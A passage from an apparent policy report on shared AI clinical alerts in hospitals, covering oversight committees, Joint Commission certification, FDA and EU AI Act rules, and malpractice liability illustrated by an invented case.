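The best-documented obstacles don't always best explain why these tools are rare. Hospitals have to test any model, but they have still installed many alerts, so the need for testing doesn't explain why shared tools in particular are rare. The lack of a budget owner fits the pattern better than any other obstacle in the table, though the evidence for it is weaker. Breast-screening programmes saved readers' time, and stroke centres gained speed that counted towards their certification and received Medicare's temporary supplement, while a ward that introduces a huddle gets none of these benefits.

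These reasons probably work together. A hospital that stood to gain would find people to build a form in its EHR and keep its staff lists accurate. Fear of liability may also play a part, but it also applies to alerts for one person.

### Whether hospitals need them at all

Shared tools might also be rare because hospitals don't need them. Nurses and physicians already talk to each other, and an ordinary alert may be enough to start the conversation. The COMPOSER and CONCERN studies give this view decent support, since deaths fell in both even though neither required staff to meet.

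However, Stanford's designers found that staff didn't always act on a known risk or voice their disagreements. An alert also can't prompt a conversation if nurses ignore it, as they did with most of Duke's early alerts. Ordinary conversation is probably enough on wards where staff know each other well and not enough on others, but the existing studies don't show how many wards fall into each group.

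A hospital could get part of the answer with little extra work by sending flags in the usual way for a few months and checking how often the nurse and the physician discuss the patient within an hour, and whether the plan changes. A compulsory huddle would add little if they already discuss nine in ten flagged patients, but it might add a lot if they discuss only three in ten.

A trial would still have to show that the extra conversations help patients. It could randomly assign wards to alert one clinician, alert both, or alert both and require a huddle. If 20% of flagged patients have an emergency when one clinician is alerted, detecting a fall to 16% would take about 1,440 flagged patients per group if patients were randomized individually, and more if whole wards were. With 2,070 flagged stays a year, one hospital would need at least two years, but five similar hospitals could finish in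 well under one.

The comparison between the last two groups matters most. If patients did just as well when both clinicians received the flag without being told to meet, hospitals could skip the huddle and spend the 690 hours on something else.

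## Committees, regulation and liability

Many large hospitals require a committee to approve a new model before staff can use it on patients. Most of the law on medical AI, like the committee's review, concerns products and organisations and gives little guidance on how clinicians should decide together.

### What Duke's committee reviews

Duke's process, Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight, is one of the best documented. The medical school's vice dean for data science and a chief quality officer from the health system lead the committee, according to Duke AI Health's *The ABCDS Oversight Committee*. Other members run groups for regulation, evaluation and implementation.

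A project team first registers its model, and the committee adds it to an inventory of Duke's AI tools. The model then goes through four phases. The team tests it on old records, then runs it silently on current patients. Next, a limited group of clinicians uses it so that Duke can see whether it helps before it goes into general use. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* describes the checkpoints as stop points and reports that 52 models were in the process when Duke published its framework in 2022.

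Duke Health's *ABCDS Oversight Fast Track Evaluation of Real World Readiness* (2024) lists evidence that a team can submit, including a training plan, screenshots and a fact sheet that users can open. The committee may also require ethics board approval before clinical use.

Duke Health keeps monitoring AI tools after approving them, so approval isn't permanent. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, a framework for heart-disease tools, lists reasons to reassess a model, such as a new software version, a different group of patients or a redesigned workflow. More false alarms or missed cases could lead the hospital to recalibrate the model or restrict its use.

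Hospitals sometimes need to withdraw a model quickly. The hospital whose sepsis alerts surged during the pandemic switched its model off. A committee that meets once a month would be too slow to make that decision, so someone needs the authority to make it the same day.

If a Duke ward wanted to send an existing alert to a second clinician and add a huddle form, the committee would probably hear of the plan, because Duke asks teams to document changes to a tool's interface, its thresholds or the decisions it supports. The committee could then ask who receives the alert at night.

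But the committee can approve the plan without settling who acts on a flag at 3 a.m., or who decides if the nurse and the physician disagree. The cardiovascular framework sensibly recommends a named clinical owner for each tool, but that person is responsible for the tool as a whole and may be unavailable when a dispute arises. If the nurse is willing to escalate the dispute, it then goes up the ward's ordinary chain of command.

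A committee's membership may affect whether anyone raises such questions. *Bridging the governance gap in health artificial intelligence*, which discusses the National Academy of Medicine's code of conduct from a nursing perspective, notes that the code calls for oversight teams of clinicians, data scientists, ethicists and patient representatives. A ward nurse on the committee would probably notice sooner than a data scientist that an alert sent only to physicians leaves out the nurse at the bedside.

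### Voluntary guidance and a certificate

The Joint Commission is a nonprofit that accredits most American health systems. The federal government relies on this accreditation when deciding which hospitals can take part in Medicare, so hospitals take the commission's standards seriously. In June 2025, the commission announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit founded by clinicians (Joint Commission, 2025).

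The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) released their first guidance on 17 September 2025, according to Katten's *New Joint Commission Guidance On The Use Of Artificial Intelligence In Healthcare*. It isn't binding. Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, list its main subjects as governance, privacy and transparency, data security, reporting of safety events, and assessment of risk and bias. Each organisation can interpret the advice on policies, local testing and monitoring to suit its circumstances, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Joint Commission, CHAI Publish Guidance on AI Development*.

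A voluntary certification followed on 1 June 2026. Joint Commission (2026) describes standards in five areas:

- governance
- data management
- reduction of risk and bias
- monitoring and evaluation of safety and performance
- transparency, education and training

The certificate covers the organisation, not its AI products, and the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026) points out that it doesn't approve particular uses of them either. A hospital with a well-run huddle and one where physicians dismiss every pop-up could therefore both earn it, if both had sound policies and monitored their tools. Good monitoring might eventually expose the second hospital's problem, but only if it covered what staff did after an alert.

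Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey announced on 29 July that it was the first system to earn the certificate, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hackensack Meridian 1st system to earn Joint Commission AI certification*. It gives staff role-specific AI training. TechTarget's *Inside Hackensack Meridian's first-in-nation Joint Commission AI certification* reports that an applicant with several hospitals must put one entity in charge of AI, and must already monitor quality and report AI-related safety events.

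The first system's consultant, BENZAIT, told Biz New Orleans that certification took three weeks, after four years of using the underlying framework. To prepare, the system added procedures on what to tell patients about AI and how staff report safety problems. BENZAIT sells help with AI governance, so it has an interest in presenting the certificate as valuable. But its account suggests that hospitals that already have a working committee can get the certificate most easily.

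### A clinical department for AI

A more ambitious proposal is to give AI its own clinical department, as hospitals do for radiology. UVA Health's *Doctors Urge Hospitals to Become ‘Artificial Intelligence Ready’* describes the plan, published in 2020 by five physicians and researchers from several American medical centres. They thought hospitals were introducing AI piecemeal and feared repeating the problems of the EHR, which many clinicians found badly suited to their work.

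The department would bring clinical and technical experts together, monitor safety and performance, do research and train clinicians. Frontline staff would help develop the tools and give feedback on them. David Stone, one of the five, acknowledged that clinicians might find the idea unnecessary "or, frankly, crazy".

For shared tools, the best argument for an AI department is that it could pay for a huddle that benefits the whole hospital but takes up ward staff's time. A committee can approve such a project but may have no money for it. But nurses and physicians might see the huddle as the AI department's project and leave others to maintain it. A small hospital could hardly staff such a department.

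### When software is a medical device

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision support for health professionals is not a device if it meets four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them:

1. The software doesn't analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or monitoring equipment, or patterns in those signals.
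2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a diagnosis, a test result or a guideline.
3. It supports the professional's judgment and doesn't replace or direct it.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that he or she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

The FDA issued this guidance on 6 January 2026, replaced it with a new version on 29 January, and still listed it as final in September. It isn't legally binding, but it shows where the agency intends to act.

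Most of the ward alerts in the earlier sections seem to fail the criteria. FDA's examples of devices include a sepsis alert and software that detects deterioration from hourly heart-rate and oxygen readings. The agency argues that a professional making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to check the software's reasoning, which increases automation bias.

The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that FDA moved its objection to urgent uses from the third criterion to the fourth, but kept the same approach. FDA also didn't define when a decision is urgent. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation for the agency, Faruq and Deoras (2026) compare two uses of the same software. It can escape enforcement if it predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from ordinary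 clinical data, but it remains under FDA's oversight if it predicts an event within 24 hours. The Deterioration Index, which Stanford used to predict emergencies within 6 to 18 hours, would presumably also be under FDA's oversight.

"Escape enforcement" refers to a new exception. Software that gives a single specific answer normally fails the third criterion. If only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules. Applied to the arrangements in this report, the guidance suggests the following:

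| Software | Probable status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis or deterioration alert | Device | Supports an urgent decision |
| Stroke alert or AI reading of mammograms | Device | Analyses images |
| Flag for risk of death within a year | Possibly a device that escapes enforcement | Gives one prediction, but not for an urgent decision |
| Ranked list of cancer drugs for a tumour board | Not a device if clinicians can check its basis | Offers options and leaves time to review them |

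If software counts as a medical device, its maker may have to meet FDA requirements before selling it, which can be expensive for a small company. Device status doesn't prevent a hospital from showing the software's output to a whole team.

The huddle form probably adds little to this burden. The Cures Act also excludes electronic patient records from the definition of a device, and the FDA allows one product to combine device and non-device functions. A form that only records what the nurse and physician thought would seem to count as record-keeping, and the score would keep its existing status.

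### A nurse who relays the score

FDA counts registered nurses as health professionals, so a nurse can be the intended user of decision support. But the fourth criterion is written as if the same person reviews the software's reasoning and makes the decision. It doesn't fit a team in which a nurse reads the score and a physician acts on it.

Suppose a nurse sees an AI score indicating that a patient has a high risk of dying within a year. She reads the explanation, finds it convincing and phones the physician, but mentions only the score. A company might argue that her review is enough, because physicians act on nurses' reports all the time. FDA might answer that the physician is relying on a score whose basis he can't check.

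FDA's answer would be closer to the criterion's purpose, but the guidance gives no example of one person relaying an output to another. The simplest solution is to show both people the explanation. The question hardly matters for Sepsis Watch, because FDA treats urgent sepsis alerts as devices regardless of who receives them.

Requiring a discussion wouldn't change the software's regulatory status either. FDA considers how urgent the decision is and how much the software automates, not how many people take part, even though two clinicians may be more likely than one to notice a mistake.

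*Addressing the "elephant in the room" of AI clinical decision support* proposed a different approach in 2022. Regulators would separate companies that sell one device to many hospitals from hospitals and vendors that adapt many tools for local use, and would regulate the second group at the level of the organisation. This would suit shared tools better, because their safety depends on local procedures as well as the model. But regulators would have to inspect how wards work, which is much harder than reviewing a product file.

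### What EHR developers must disclose

Since January 2025, a separate American rule, ONC's HTI-1, has required developers of federally certified EHRs to give users 31 items of information about each predictive model they supply. The items include the intended users, uses to avoid, and how the developer tested the model for accuracy and fairness.

This could help a nurse and a physician who disagree about a score, although few people will read 31 items during a huddle. It would be more useful to the committee that chooses the model.

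In December 2025, ONC proposed removing these "model card" requirements as part of HTI-5, a broader plan to cut regulation. Hospitals should check whether the change is final before they rely on getting the information. They can still ask for it in their contracts, but a small hospital has little bargaining power with a large EHR vendor.

HTI-1 also requires something close to a shared record. For decision support based on explicit rules, such as a reminder drawn from a guideline, the EHR must be able to export users' feedback along with the user, action taken, date and location. This export would show that a nurse accepted a suggestion and a physician rejected it, which the CDS Hooks feedback message can't do. But the requirement doesn't cover predictive models, including those that generate deterioration flags.

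### Human oversight in the European Union

The EU's AI Act sets stricter requirements for AI it classes as high-risk, including AI in medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale. Under the EU's device rules, software that influences treatment decisions generally needs such an assessment, so the stricter requirements probably apply to many of the alerts and scan readers in use.

Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also ensure that they can remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

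Article 26 applies to deployers, the organisations that use the system, such as hospitals. They must follow the maker's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it may present a serious risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they use it in the workplace, they must tell the affected workers beforehand.

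Six months is a short time to keep logs for breast screening, because a missed cancer may appear much later, and the hospital would then need the log to find out whether the software had flagged the scan.

The word "authority" could matter more for teams. If a hospital assigns oversight of a sepsis alert to a nurse who can only phone a physician, it isn't clear that she has the authority she needs. Naming a senior physician she can call in a dispute would strengthen the hospital's position, but the Act doesn't require it.

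When an AI system identifies someone remotely by their face or another physical feature, Article 14 usually requires at least two people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. Legislators did not extend this requirement to medical AI, which seems reasonable for alerts too urgent to wait for a second person's confirmation.

None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028. The date is 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, including the triage of emergency patients.

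### A nurse, a physician and a model disagree

In an invented American case, Mr Ortega, 58, is recovering from bowel surgery. At 2 a.m., a flag puts his risk of deteriorating at 20%. The nurse finds him pale and restless, thinks the risk is much higher, and asks the physician to come. The physician considers the risk negligible, overrides the flag with the reason "expected pain after surgery" and orders a painkiller by phone. The nurse doesn't call anyone else. At 5:30, Mr Ortega dies of internal bleeding.

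His family can't sue the model, but they have several possible defendants:

| Defendant | Likely claim | Main difficulty for the family |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | Should have examined him | Showing that an examination would probably have saved him |
| Nurse | Should have called a more senior clinician | She reported her concern and couldn't order treatment |
| Hospital | Answers for its employees, and had no clear procedure for disputes | The physician may not be an employee |
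| Software company | Sold a defective product | The warning was correct |

The claim against the physician depends on the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably careful physician would have done in the same situation. Overriding the flag isn't negligent in itself, since four out of five patients with such a flag don't deteriorate. Refusing to examine a patient the nurse had seen and was worried about is much harder to defend.

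The override proves that someone using the physician's account responded to the flag at a certain time and gave a certain reason. He therefore can't argue that he never knew of the warning. The override doesn't prove that his reason was bad or that his decision caused the death. If he had written "blood pressure and pulse normal at 1:45, will examine at 3:00", the record might have helped him.

A missing override is even weaker evidence, since the flag may never have reached him.

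Either side could also use the nurse's entry. It shows that she recognised the danger, which supports the claim against the physician, but it raises the question of why she stopped after one call.

Federal and state laws keep some hospital safety reviews out of court, but generally not the patient's own record. The family's lawyer is therefore likely to obtain what the nurse and the physician enter in a shared form during the night, but may not be able to obtain a confidential review written a week later.

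### Decided cases and predictions

Courts dealt with disagreements between nurses and physicians long before AI. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), a young man lost part of his leg after a physician put on a cast that cut off the circulation. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the hospital, reasoning that the jury could have found the nurses should have recognised the danger, told the physician and, if he failed to act, gone to the hospital's authorities.

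The decision is binding only in Illinois, and it doesn't show how a court would treat a flag with many false alarms. But its reasoning fits Mr Ortega's case well. A hospital that gives nurses a clear way to take concerns to someone above the physician helps them meet a duty they may already have.

Court decisions about AI itself are scarce. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools*, examined 51 American cases in which software was involved in a physical injury, and few of them concerned AI. Some plaintiffs blamed defects in care-management software, and others blamed physicians who had followed a wrong software recommendation. These cases can suggest how courts might reason about a prediction model, but they don't settle the question.

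Much of what people say about AI liability is therefore prediction. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, expected the law to protect physicians who follow the standard of care, even if an AI had correctly recommended something else. They also thought that using AI might become part of the standard. If so, physicians might have to justify ignoring AI flags that they can safely ignore now.

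*AI for IMPACTS Framework for Evaluating the Long-Term Real-World Impacts*, a review of how to evaluate AI tools for clinicians, reports a lack of clear guidelines on whether the developer, the institution or the clinician is liable. *From scanner to scalpel*, on AI in radiology and neurosurgery, predicts that all three will share responsibility in some cases. Neither paper settles how a court would divide blame between a nurse and a physician who saw the same AI output.

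### What mock jurors thought

Experiments with mock jurors offer some evidence about how ordinary people might judge such cases. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, had 2,000 American adults read about a physician who received AI advice on a drug dose. The AI recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm.

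Participants judged the physician more favourably for accepting the AI's advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, rejecting its advice offered no similar protection, even though the physician then gave standard care. Following the AI and following ordinary practice therefore both seemed to count in a physician's favour.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues described to participants a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. When the AI had found the bleed, 73% of participants sided with the patient, compared with 50% when the AI had missed it too. Telling participants the AI's error rates could make them more lenient toward the radiologist.

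This would hurt the defense of Mr Ortega's physician, who disagreed with a flag that turned out to be right. The physician's lawyer would want the jury to know how often such flags are false alarms. The nurse's opinion would probably hurt the defense more than the flag, because she had examined the patient, but neither experiment included a nurse or a second physician.

The participants also read short descriptions and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case together. Most malpractice claims never reach a jury. A useful next experiment would keep the patient and the flag the same and vary only whether the nurse agreed with the physician and whether the two had followed a procedure for settling disputes.

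### Ignored more than discouraged

Neither American nor EU law appears to forbid hospitals from showing an AI output to a care team, requiring a discussion or recording separate opinions. But no rule requires hospitals to do any of these things, and they get no regulatory credit for doing them.

Liability may still discourage shared tools indirectly. Some of Duke's emergency physicians already feared malpractice claims over Sepsis Watch calls, and a form that preserves the nurse's disagreement would add to that fear. There seems to be no evidence that this fear has stopped a hospital from adopting a shared tool. It is also partly misplaced, because ordinary charts and phone logs can reveal the same disagreement, usually with less of the physician's reasoning.

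The Joint Commission could probably do more here than a change in device law, because it already examines hospitals' procedures. It could ask certified hospitals to name who must respond to each urgent AI alert and who decides when clinicians disagree. Hospitals could meet that requirement without a huddle, but they would have to settle both questions, which a committee's approval can leave open.
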